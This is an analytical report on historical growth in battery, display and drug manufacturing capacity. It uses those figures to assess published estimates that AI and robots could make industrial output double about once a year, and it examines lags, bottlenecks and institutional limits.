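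### World battery capacity and output

The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks both battery factories and battery use. The world's nameplate battery manufacturing capacity passed 4,000 GWh a year at the end of 2025, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). The table also draws on the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2025* (2025), *Global EV Outlook 2024* (2024) and *The State of Clean Technology Manufacturing* (2023). The 2020 figures come from S&P Global's *Top electric vehicle markets dominate lithium-ion battery capacity growth* (2021), and China's share in 2021 comes from BloombergNEF's *U.S. Narrows Gap With China In Race To Dominate Battery Value Chain* (2021).

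| Year | Capacity at year end (GWh) | China's share of capacity | Output (GWh) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 455 | 77% | — | — |
| 2021 | about 900 | 80% | 340 | about 50% |
| 2022 | about 1,540 | 75% | 550–660 | 45–54% |
| 2023 | 2,500 | nearly 85% | over 800 | about 40% |
| 2024 | 3,300 | 85% | about 1,200 | about 41% |
| 2025 | over 4,000 | over 80% | about 1,600 | about 44% |

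The utilization column shows each year's output as a share of the average of capacity at the start and end of that year. The 2021 capacity is calculated from the 72 percent growth that the IEA reported for 2022. The IEA first put 2022 output at 660 GWh, but its *Advancing Clean Technology Manufacturing* (2024) implies about 550 GWh.

The last two output figures count batteries put into use, which can differ from production when companies build up stocks. The 2025 figure is a McKinsey estimate cited in Mercom India's *Global Lithium-Ion Battery Market Surpassed $150 Billion in 2025*. It fits the IEA's finding that electric vehicles used 1,200 GWh of batteries that year, more than 70 percent of the total.

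Counts of battery capacity vary widely. Using a database of manufacturers' announcements, S&P Global (2023) put the world total at 2,800 GWh in March 2023, about 80 percent above the IEA-based figure for three months earlier. Much of the increase from the company's 2020 figure of 455 GWh, which would imply that capacity doubled every ten months, probably comes from the change in counting.

### Doubling times

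The next table shows the fastest growth over one, three and five years. Capacity growth is given as a range because the starting point is uncertain. Subtracting the IEA's figures for capacity added in 2021 and 2022 leaves about 600 GWh at the end of 2020, a third more than S&P Global's figure. The one-year figure for vehicle batteries comes from Ro (2022), in *SNE Research*.

| What grew | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
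|---|---|---|---|
| Cell capacity | 2022 | 60–72% | 15–18 months |
| Cell capacity | 2020–2023 | 61–76% | 15–18 months |
| Cell capacity | 2020–2025 | 46–54% | 19–22 months |
| Cell output | 2022 | 62–94% | 13–17 months |
| Batteries in new electric vehicles | 2021 | 102% | 12 months |
| Batteries in new electric vehicles | 2020–2023 | about 64% | 17 months |
| Batteries in new electric vehicles | 2020–2025 | about 48% | 21 months |

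Growth was slower over longer periods. Battery demand rose more than fortyfold between 2010 and 2024, according to the IEA's *How can innovation help secure future battery markets and mineral supplies?* (2025), so it doubled about every 2.6 years.

### Growth from a small base

A small industry can double its capacity by opening one or two plants. The IEA reported that American cell capacity rose by 85 percent in 2022, but only to 105 GWh. The increase of about 48 GWh was slightly more than the capacity of the first phase of CATL's Debrecen plant. In 2025, capacity outside China, the European Union and the United States almost doubled, largely because of one British plant and several investments in Southeast Asia.

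China's battery capacity also grew from a small base. It rose more than fivefold between 2015 and 2018, according to S&P Global, so it doubled every 16 months or faster. Subsidies for electric cars created the demand, and until 2019 they covered only cars with batteries from Chinese makers. Many of the new plants made poor cells. Good cells were scarce while the worst plants had far too much capacity, so nameplate capacity grew faster than the supply of cells that carmakers wanted.

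The number of planned plants can grow even faster than nameplate capacity. *Written Testimony of Simon Moores* (2020), given to the US Senate, reports that the number of very large battery plants had risen from 17 to 142 in two and a half years. That is a doubling every ten months, but the count included plants not yet built. Only 53 of China's 107 were running. The US count had risen from three to nine, but the only ones running were the same three as in 2017.

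The boom of 2021 to 2023 is more impressive because the world already had hundreds of gigawatt-hours of capacity when it began. Output had grown more slowly when the industry was smaller. It was 40 GWh in 2014, according to Fully Charged's *The Rise of the EV Battery Megafactories*, and 80 GWh in 2016, according to earlier testimony to the US Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. It reached 340 GWh five years later, having doubled about every 2.4 years since 2016.

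One reason is that a decade ago, nearly half of all batteries went into portable electronics, presumably a slower-growing market. The market for car batteries was growing quickly, but it was too small a share of the total to raise overall growth much.

### The Gen 10 forecast

Public figures on display capacity are patchier than those on batteries, and often cover a single fab or one size of glass. In the best-known growth forecast, cited by Hendy, IHS expected capacity for the largest glass (Gen 10 and above) to grow by 59 percent a year to 2022, doubling about every 18 months.

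If the forecast started from 2017, it implied that capacity would grow tenfold in five years, from about 72,000 sheets a month to the 735,000 that IHS thought possible. Nearly all of the starting capacity must have been at Sharp's Sakai fab, since BOE's Hefei fab made its first panels only in December 2017.

BOE and CSOT then built four fabs with a combined capacity of about 428,000 sheets. Sakai brings the total to 500,000, which implies growth of 47 percent a year and a doubling time of 21 to 22 months. This assumes that all four had reached their planned size by the end of 2022, which isn't certain for CSOT's t7. It also leaves out the Foxconn and Sharp fab in Guangzhou, which would bring the total closer to the forecast.

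The forecast doubling time was therefore only three or four months too short, but the error compounded, so the forecast capacity was nearly 50 percent too high.

Growth this fast depended on starting from one fab. Another five years at 59 percent a year would have taken capacity from 735,000 sheets to about 7.5 million, which would need 56 more fabs the size of BOE's in Hefei. By Hendy's estimate, the same four Chinese fabs would have added at most about 35 percent to world capacity for large panels over five years. At that rate, world capacity would take more than eleven years to double, though other new fabs would shorten that time and closures would lengthen it.

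China's share grew much faster than total capacity. China had no capacity on this size of glass until BOE opened in Hefei, but by the end of the expansion it had about 86 percent of the 500,000 sheets. The rest was at Sakai, which closed in 2024.

### The fastest-growing companies

CATL grew faster than the battery industry in 2021, when the capacity of its batteries in new vehicles rose by 168 percent to about 100 GWh, according to Ro. At that rate it would have doubled every eight or nine months. CALB, another Chinese company, kept up rapid growth for longer. Autovista24's *How many EV batteries were produced globally in 2024?* reported that CALB's output rose from 4.2 GWh in 2020 to 39.8 GWh in 2024, which means it doubled about every 15 months. By 2024 its growth had slowed to 58 percent a year, a rate that doubles output every 18 months.

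Companies rarely publish how much of their growth comes from new plants, faster lines or better yield, but better yield can't explain much of CALB's growth. Even if the company had gone from scrapping half its cells to scrapping none, it would still have had to put nearly five times as many cells into production.

CATL's output grew 2.3-fold from 2022 to 2025. Calculated from its accounts, roughly 82 percent of that growth came from new capacity and 18 percent from fuller use of capacity, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the two parts add up. "New capacity" can mean faster machines in an old building as well as a new plant.

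Many Chinese companies grow by expanding plants they already have. According to the IEA, expansions made up over 40 percent of the capacity that companies had announced in China as of early 2024, while new plants made up 80 percent of announced capacity in the United States and the European Union. An existing plant has trained staff and working utilities, which probably helped Chinese companies grow faster.

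In displays, BOE doubled its Gen 10.5 capacity in about two years by bringing its Wuhan fab up to the size of the one in Hefei. Yield mattered more at its flexible OLED plant B7, where improvements in yield may have accounted for about half of the jump in output in late 2018, measured on the same logarithmic scale. B7 could gain this much only because its yield had been around ten percent. A plant already at 90 percent yield can raise its output by at most 11 percent by improving yield.

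### Why battery growth slowed

Growth in cell capacity fell to about 45 percent in 2023 and roughly 30 percent in each of the next two years, even though companies didn't build less. They added about 580 GWh in 2022, 780 in 2023, 800 in 2024 and between 700 and 1,000 in 2025. The growth rate fell because each year's additions were measured against a larger existing capacity.

Companies began increasing construction more slowly, most likely because demand was weak relative to capacity. In 2023, China used less than 40 percent of its maximum cell output, according to the IEA's *Trends in electric vehicle batteries*. The agency defines the maximum as 85 percent of nameplate capacity, so China used less than 34 percent of that capacity, not counting batteries for portable electronics. The average price of a battery pack fell by 20 percent in 2024, partly because minerals became cheaper and partly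 because manufacturers competed hard for customers.

Investment in factories for batteries, electric cars, solar panels and other energy technologies then fell from nearly $220 billion in 2023 to less than $200 billion in 2025, according to the IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025*. Solar and wind account for part of the fall, but completed and cancelled battery projects also outweighed new ones.

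The strongest companies were less affected. CATL had an operating margin of 18 percent in 2025 and ran its plants at 97 percent of capacity. The rest of the industry used just under 30 percent of its capacity that year. Much of the idle capacity therefore belongs to companies that may be unable to make cells as cheaply or as well as CATL does.

Some of these plants couldn't have run at full speed even with more orders. The IEA says most battery plants take more than five years to get close to their nominal output, and at least 85 percent of world capacity at the end of 2025 was less than five years old. Technical problems probably matter more outside China. S&P Global puts scrap rates at less than ten percent in China and 30 to 40 percent globally, a wider gap than Fraunhofer's averages suggest. Demand was also weak in Europe. S&P Global cut its forecast of European battery demand in 2025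 by more than 40 percent, and Automotive Cells Company, a joint venture of Stellantis, Mercedes-Benz and TotalEnergies, paused work on two plants.

### How fast could battery capacity have grown?

The growth rates of 2024 and 2025 understate how fast companies could have built plants if they had been able to sell more cells. The rates from 2020 to 2023 are a better guide, because carmakers were short of good batteries for part of that time and investors were willing to pay for new plants.

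Analysts underestimated how quickly the battery industry could add capacity. In February 2021, S&P Global expected world manufacturing capacity to reach 1,447 GWh in 2025. It soon raised the forecast to 2,800 GWh, but actual capacity was over 4,000 GWh. Wood Mackenzie expected China's capacity to grow from 345 GWh in 2020 to more than 800 GWh by 2030, but it had passed 800 GWh by the end of 2022.

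Output could also have grown without any new plants. If the capacity in place at the end of 2025 ran at 85 percent, the IEA's maximum, it would produce about 3,400 GWh a year, more than twice what the world used in 2025. The younger plants would first have to finish ramping up. Factories for electrode materials shouldn't limit output, since China's capacity in 2023 was almost four times world demand for cathode materials in electric vehicles and nine times demand for anode materials. Mines might limit it, since lithium prices more than doubled in the year to early 2026, partly because demand grew faster than expected.

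Even with enough customers, money would limit growth. In 2023, companies invested about $110 billion in battery manufacturing and added 780 GWh of capacity, which works out to roughly $140 million per gigawatt-hour. At that rate, doubling 2025 capacity in a single year would cost about $560 billion, five times the 2023 investment. This estimate is rough because much of the money spent in 2023 went into plants that opened later.

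### Why display growth slowed

Display makers ran into falling prices rather than an obvious technical limit. BOE's Hefei fab ramped up quickly but made almost no profit in 2020.

Overcapacity spreads easily between display markets. Hendy points out that a fab for large glass can make almost any smaller panel, so a company with too few orders for 65-inch televisions can switch to other sizes, which pushes down their prices. Prices for the largest panels start high but fall quickly once several companies can make them. Smaller fabs then become less profitable and some eventually close, which slows the growth of total capacity even as new fabs open.

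Local-government money probably delayed this slowdown in China by letting BOE keep building when prices were low.

### Chips and biologic medicines

Growth in leading-edge chip capacity is hard to compare with these figures because the processes that count as leading-edge keep changing. A fab can drop out of the category without losing any capacity when a newer process arrives, and another can enter it by replacing some of its machines. Wafer counts also don't include the gain from fitting more transistors on each wafer.

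At TSMC's Arizona site, the planned doubling in about two and a half years starts from a single fab, and most of the company's production is in Taiwan.

Samsung Biologics, a large maker of biologic drugs, opened its fifth plant 22 months after completing its fourth. The fifth is three quarters as large as the fourth. If the fourth had been its only plant, the company's capacity would have grown by 75 percent, a doubling time of 2.3 years. It already had three other plants, so the actual doubling time was longer.

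Reactor volume can also understate growth in the amount of medicine a company makes, because it leaves out improvements in titre.

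## What these industries suggest about an AI-driven industrial explosion

At its fastest, the world's battery-cell capacity doubled every 15 to 18 months, with people building and running the plants. Several researchers have estimated how fast industry could grow if AI and robots did that work. Two of the three estimates below put industry's doubling time at about a year. The third covers only robot production and assumes that people make the robots.

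### Three estimates

In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect the world's stock of robots and other machines to replicate itself about once a year at first. They assume today's physical technology, with cheap and abundant AI to run it. They prefer to estimate the replication time by comparing what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, they would have needed about two years to reproduce those buildings and equipment if they had made nothing else.

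Davidson and Hadshar adjust this figure to a year or less. Human labour makes up roughly half the cost of production, which slows the copying, but automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four. The simple division also leaves out compounding, since new factories would help to build the next ones. Compounding shortens the unadjusted figure from two years to 1.4, though wear and construction time would lengthen it again.

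As a check, they ask how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A $100,000 robot doing the work of six labourers, each paid $40,000 a year, would take five months. Having to build new factories for the robots raises this to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineering lowers it to about one year. They call this a rough research note, and it isn't entirely consistent, since one closing line puts the first doublings at "a few years".

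In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI estimate how many robots manufacturers could make if demand suddenly became almost unlimited. They assume that ordinary managers and workers run the factories, and mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots.

Part of their evidence comes from wars. American fighter-plane production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War boom and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the cases they consider most comparable, growth sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar shock today would cut the doubling time for established types of robot, such as industrial arms, to between 10 and 16 months. Two of their six main cases fall outside the 1.4 to 2.2 range. American synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold a year, while growth in small military drone production sped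 up by a factor of only about 1.2.

Denain and Rivière think that, with unlimited money, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China, where 10 to 12 months is usual, and more than two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant could take six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. If every suitable reducer went into humanoids, today's output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025.

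If the shock came at the end of 2027, they think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Output would have to double every six to eight months from the 200,000 a year they project for 2027. That is very fast growth, though from a tiny base.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates the growth of a whole automated economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. The paper uses US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one uses.

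If *x* is a list of every industry's output, an economy that reinvests everything has to satisfy

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *Ax* is the materials and services that industries use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *Bx* is all the equipment and buildings needed to produce *x*. The output left after the first two uses goes into new capital, so the economy grows at rate *g*. Binder finds that the mix of industries that allows the highest *g* is heavy on machinery, metals and construction.

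Binder finds that such an economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. His technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, includes short construction lags and gives a doubling time of 1.2 years if factories run as hard as they could in an emergency, and nine months if they never stop. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, the economy would still double in just over two years at today's utilization, before construction lags.

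Today's economy could not start growing at that rate immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder estimates that energy output would take about four years to double after full automation and about half as long to double again.

| | Forethought | Denain and Rivière | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What doubles | Robots and other machines | Yearly production of robots | Physical output of an automated economy |
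| Main evidence | Value of factories and of what they make | Wartime production, factory build times and parts supply | Purchases and equipment of 402 industries |
| Who does the work | Robots run by AI | People | Robots run by AI |
| Doubling time | About 1 year | 10–16 months for established types | About 1 year, or under 2 with construction time |

The agreement between Forethought and Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on the US government's figures for the value of factories and equipment, and Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for helping to suggest their preferred method.

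Binder and Epoch also both use Tesla's first Shanghai factory as a benchmark for fast construction. Denain and Rivière count eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, while *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives 168 days. Tesla says ten months. The factory is a poor guide to how quickly anyone could copy a cell plant or a chip fab, because it bought its battery cells from suppliers.

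### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a group of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new one to help predict it. Someone planning a battery plant might look up how long the last twenty took to build, instead of trusting the schedule. Deciding which cases are similar is difficult. *Explosive Growth from Substitution*, an essay on AI and the Industrial Revolution, recommends identifying the mechanism behind a historical episode, and warns that something's current growth rate is a poor guide to how fast it can keep growing once it is ten times larger.

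Denain and Rivière chose wartime production as a comparison because a sudden rise in demand drove it. They aren't sure in which direction the comparison is biased. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour might attract far more money than any case on their list, but wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made.

Batteries, displays and drugs are a reference class for copying complicated factories. As a guide to an industrial explosion, they have several weaknesses.

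Copying factories has relied mostly on human labor. LG had to hire and train operators in Poland, and TSMC couldn't find enough workers in Arizona to install its tools. If AI and robots removed these labor constraints, companies could copy factories faster than they ever have.

Weak demand also gave battery and display makers good reasons not to build faster, so their growth rates may understate what was physically possible.

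But the same growth rates look too favourable in another way, because battery plants don't build battery plants. Battery makers bought their machines, steel and construction work from a much larger economy, and investors and governments paid for much of it. Fraunhofer's scrap costs imply that a gigawatt-hour of cells sells for about 83 million euros. At CATL's 2025 operating margin of 18 percent, a plant would need eight or nine years of profit to pay for a copy at the industry's 2023 investment cost. This estimate is very rough, but it is so much longer than 18 months that the industry can't have paid for its fastest growth out of profits.

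Outside investment could speed up robot production in the same way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that investors would put large sums into robots that earned back their cost in under six months, so the stock of robots could grow faster than its own earnings could fund. A single industry can grow this way for a while, but industry as a whole can't, because every supplier has to grow too.

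Drug plants are also less useful as a reference class because much of the work in a transfer goes into showing that the medicine hasn't changed, and an economy doesn't need medicines to build robots. Their record applies mostly to products whose makers have to prove that a copy is safe.

These industries therefore provide better evidence of how long a copy takes than of how fast an automated economy would grow.

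### How delays affect the doubling time

The following illustration is this report's own and uses round numbers. Its equation has the same form as a simple model in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*.

Suppose a single kind of factory makes everything needed to build more factories. Each unit of capital produces *r* units of reinvested output a year, and that output takes *L* years to become a working factory. The capacity that opens today therefore comes from what the economy produced *L* years ago, when it was smaller. If the economy grows at a steady rate *g*, it was smaller by a factor of exp(−*gL*), so

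*g* = *r* · exp(−*gL*)

The doubling time is 0.693/*g*. Because *g* is a continuous rate, a value of 0.7 means output slightly more than doubles in a year. The table uses *r* = 0.7, which is close to Binder's growth rates before accounting for construction lags.

| Lag (years) | Growth rate *g* | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 2.0 |

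The average lag between spending and output is shorter than the construction time because a company spends money throughout a project. If spending is even, a two-year build has a lag of about a year. The production ramp adds about half its length to the lag if output rises steadily.

BOE's Hefei fab took 27 months to reach mass production and about 11 more to reach full capacity, which gives a lag of 19 months and a doubling time of 1.8 years. Tesla's Shanghai car plant would have a lag of around half a year. CATL's Debrecen plant would have a lag of about two years even if it ramped up in twelve months, which would be quick for a cell plant.

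The doubling time can be shorter than the lag, because factories keep starting new copies while earlier ones are under construction. With a four-year lag, the economy would double every 2.7 years.

Long lags reduce the benefit of better factories. Doubling *r* to 1.4 halves the doubling time if there is no lag, but with a two-year lag the doubling time only falls from 2.0 years to 1.4. This matters for more ambitious forecasts such as *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, which estimates that production methods redesigned for cheap robot labour could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months without any new technology. At that speed, a delay of a few months is a large part of the doubling time.

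Many factories in a fast-growing economy would also be very young. With a one-year lag, about 36 percent of working capacity would be less than a year old. If those factories had the scrap rates of new battery plants, the doubling time would rise from 1.55 years to about 1.7. If they also ran at half speed in their first year, it would be about 1.85. In both cases, *r* = 0.7 is taken as the output of a mature plant with year-five scrap rates. Problems that a battery maker normally solves within a few years would persist across the economy, because so many plants would always be new.

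### What AI and robots could shorten

Faster design helps less with a copy than with a new kind of plant, because the company already has most of the drawings. AI could still adapt the layout to a new site and check it against local building codes. AI would help more at companies that start building before they have finished designing the process, as many battery makers do.

Construction and installation offer a bigger saving. Robots could work around the clock, and Binder thinks they might put up large industrial buildings in three to six months. Robots could also bring the skills of experienced installers to many sites at once. When Korean specialists had to leave the Hyundai and LG battery plant in Georgia, almost nobody in the United States could replace them. If AI systems had learned to install the plant's machines, the companies could have run copies of those systems at every plant,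 though they would still have needed enough robots to do the physical work.

AI could also help find faults, but the gain depends on how long the factory takes to produce test results. Suppose engineers on a battery line wait two weeks for the results of each trial, then spend a week analysing them. They can complete about 17 rounds a year. If AI did the analysis instantly, they could complete 26, about 50 percent more. On a chip line with a three-month wait and two weeks of analysis, instant analysis would add only about 15 percent.

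The larger gain may come from sharing results. Twenty plants with nearly identical lines could each try a different setting, and AI could compare the results at once. Small differences between plants would make these comparisons harder, which would be a good reason to copy equipment closely.

Training time could shrink the most. Warren's simulators helped new workers learn the line, but each person still had to practise, whereas robots could all receive the same control software in minutes. Copying software would also help transfer knowledge missing from the instruction manual, if AI systems had run the original plant and recorded what they did. The robots would still need some testing in each new plant, because a worn part or a slightly different machine could cause problems.

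### What may resist

Some processes take time however good the workers are. Binder's list of physical limits includes the time needed for concrete to set, furnace linings to cure and cells to grow. Companies can work around some of these limits. Concrete parts can cure elsewhere while builders prepare the site, much as suppliers of modular drug plants make cleanrooms in advance.

Ageing tests for battery cells are harder to avoid. AI might learn to predict defects that appear slowly from earlier measurements, but engineers would have to check the predictions against cells that had completed the full test. They would probably have to check again after changing the cell.

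The supply of tools may be the hardest limit to judge. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* counts only the time needed to make a machine, not the wait to get it. A large electrical transformer, for example, takes about three months to make, but customers may wait years for one. Leaving out the wait is reasonable once suppliers have grown as fast as their customers, but it is much too optimistic for the first few years. Canon Tokki's customers waited two years for OLED evaporators even though the company had doubled its output, and a sudden rush to build robot factories could create similar queues for many machines at once.

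Binder also assumes that permits take no time in that part of his analysis. AI could prepare applications and answer regulators' questions quickly, but a court case or a public consultation takes as long as the law and the people involved require.

The timing of a permit also matters, because a delay ties up little capital before construction but, once the factory is finished, idles all the capital invested in it. In the model above, a six-month wait at the end of a project with a one-year lag would raise the doubling time from 1.55 years to about 1.8. CATL waited between four and nine months at Debrecen.

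Trial batches are hard to speed up for a similar reason. A drug maker with spare reactors could run several batches at once, but each would still take weeks to grow and test. Batches made at the same time also provide little evidence of whether the process drifts from month to month. But much of the time in a normal transfer goes to waiting and poor organization, so AI might shorten it a good deal without changing how regulators judge the result.

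### Could one scarce part stop everything?

An automated economy could stall if it ran short of something it couldn't replace. Reducers are one candidate, but Denain and Rivière expect their makers to expand, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase by 2030 is plausible if demand surges suddenly. Making reducers takes much less precision than making chips and doesn't require a cleanroom.

Raw materials are a more general worry. Mining makes up only about one percent of output in Binder's automated economy, so he argues that even much more expensive ores would barely slow its growth. But he expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

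Some tasks may also remain beyond robots. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of people. This assumes the remaining task is easy to learn. If it were installing lithography machines, most of those workers would be little help for years. A shortage of such skills held up TSMC in Arizona.

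Input-output tables can also hide a scarce input because they combine many products in each industry. A table may show that chip equipment is a small expense without showing that only one company makes a vital machine. In the comments on Part 1, Binder accepts that he could have missed a chip bottleneck for this reason.

### Chips as the slowest part

In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a Samsung engineer who develops AI for an American fab argues that chips would be a bottleneck. He imagines AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. Capacity for advanced chips now grows by about 14 percent a year, and he thinks such AI would raise this only to 16.8 to 18.2 percent over the next two or three years, even with capable humanoid robots. The doubling time would fall from 5.3 years to a little over four.

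He expects AI to speed up planning, defect analysis and technician training. But fabs already move wafers automatically, so robots would mainly replace repair and maintenance staff. Companies would want months of proof before trusting robots with such expensive machines. EUV machines also take four to five months to assemble, and fabs still have to run real wafers to discover how thousands of steps interact.

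He admits that his estimate of a 20 to 30 percent improvement is a guess. It also covers only the next few years, so it doesn't show how fast the industry could grow once its suppliers had expanded. Still, someone with fab experience is more likely than an economist working from a table of figures to know which delays are hard to shorten.

Binder answers that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy can allow for slow fabs by building more of them early. In the lag model, if the economy grew at 0.45 a year and fabs took two years longer than other factories, chipmakers would have to commit about 2.4 times as much capital for the same output. That is affordable if chips are a few percent of the total. Building early doesn't help if growth starts suddenly, because the extra fabs would have to have been ordered two years before.

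Much also depends on how much computing a robot worker needs. Binder's central estimate is that a $425,000 share of a data centre, built around a server with eight AI chips, could replace about 130 workers. If each robot worker needed 100 times as much computing, the same share would replace only one or two. At $70,000 a year per worker, the owner would need nearly five years to earn back the cost. Binder says that a 1,000-fold increase in computing needs could be a strong drag on growth, though he expects falling computing costs to remove that drag soon.

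Older kinds of chip might be enough for some tasks, such as controlling a robot's motors, and the fabs that make them are easier to copy. The AI that directs the robot needs more advanced chips, so an economy with plenty of robots could still be short of the chips to run them.

### Do organizations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but argue that human and organizational change will limit the speed more than AI's capabilities will. In their example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but companies still have to test them in clinical trials that take years. They don't regard such delays as fixed, and want to study how institutions could shorten them. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet.

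The factory cases give considerable support to the argument that companies don't necessarily reorganize themselves to do what a technology makes possible. CATL had a nearly finished plant in Hungary and couldn't start it. Drug companies put up with slow transfers, though McKinsey estimates that better organization could have cut their length by more than half.

Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He expects AI workers to fit into companies much as skilled new employees do, which should be easier than adapting to a new kind of machine. If one country or state restricted automated factories, another could allow them and become much richer. Companies and governments would then have to reinvest heavily to keep up with their rivals.

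Competition sped up some of these projects. Lin-gang's authorities planned Tesla's second Shanghai plant themselves, and Chinese cities paid for display fabs that private investors might have refused to fund. Competition also led to overcapacity, after which battery and display makers slowed down. An automated economy could avoid such a slowdown only if somebody kept wanting more factories, for example because governments were competing for military power.

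Slow institutions would probably affect both terms of the lag model. If people chose to consume half of what the economy produced, *r* would fall from 0.7 to 0.35. If permits and reorganization also kept the lag at two years, the doubling time would be about 3.1 years. That is roughly three times Binder's headline figure, but the economy would still grow more than ninefold in a decade.
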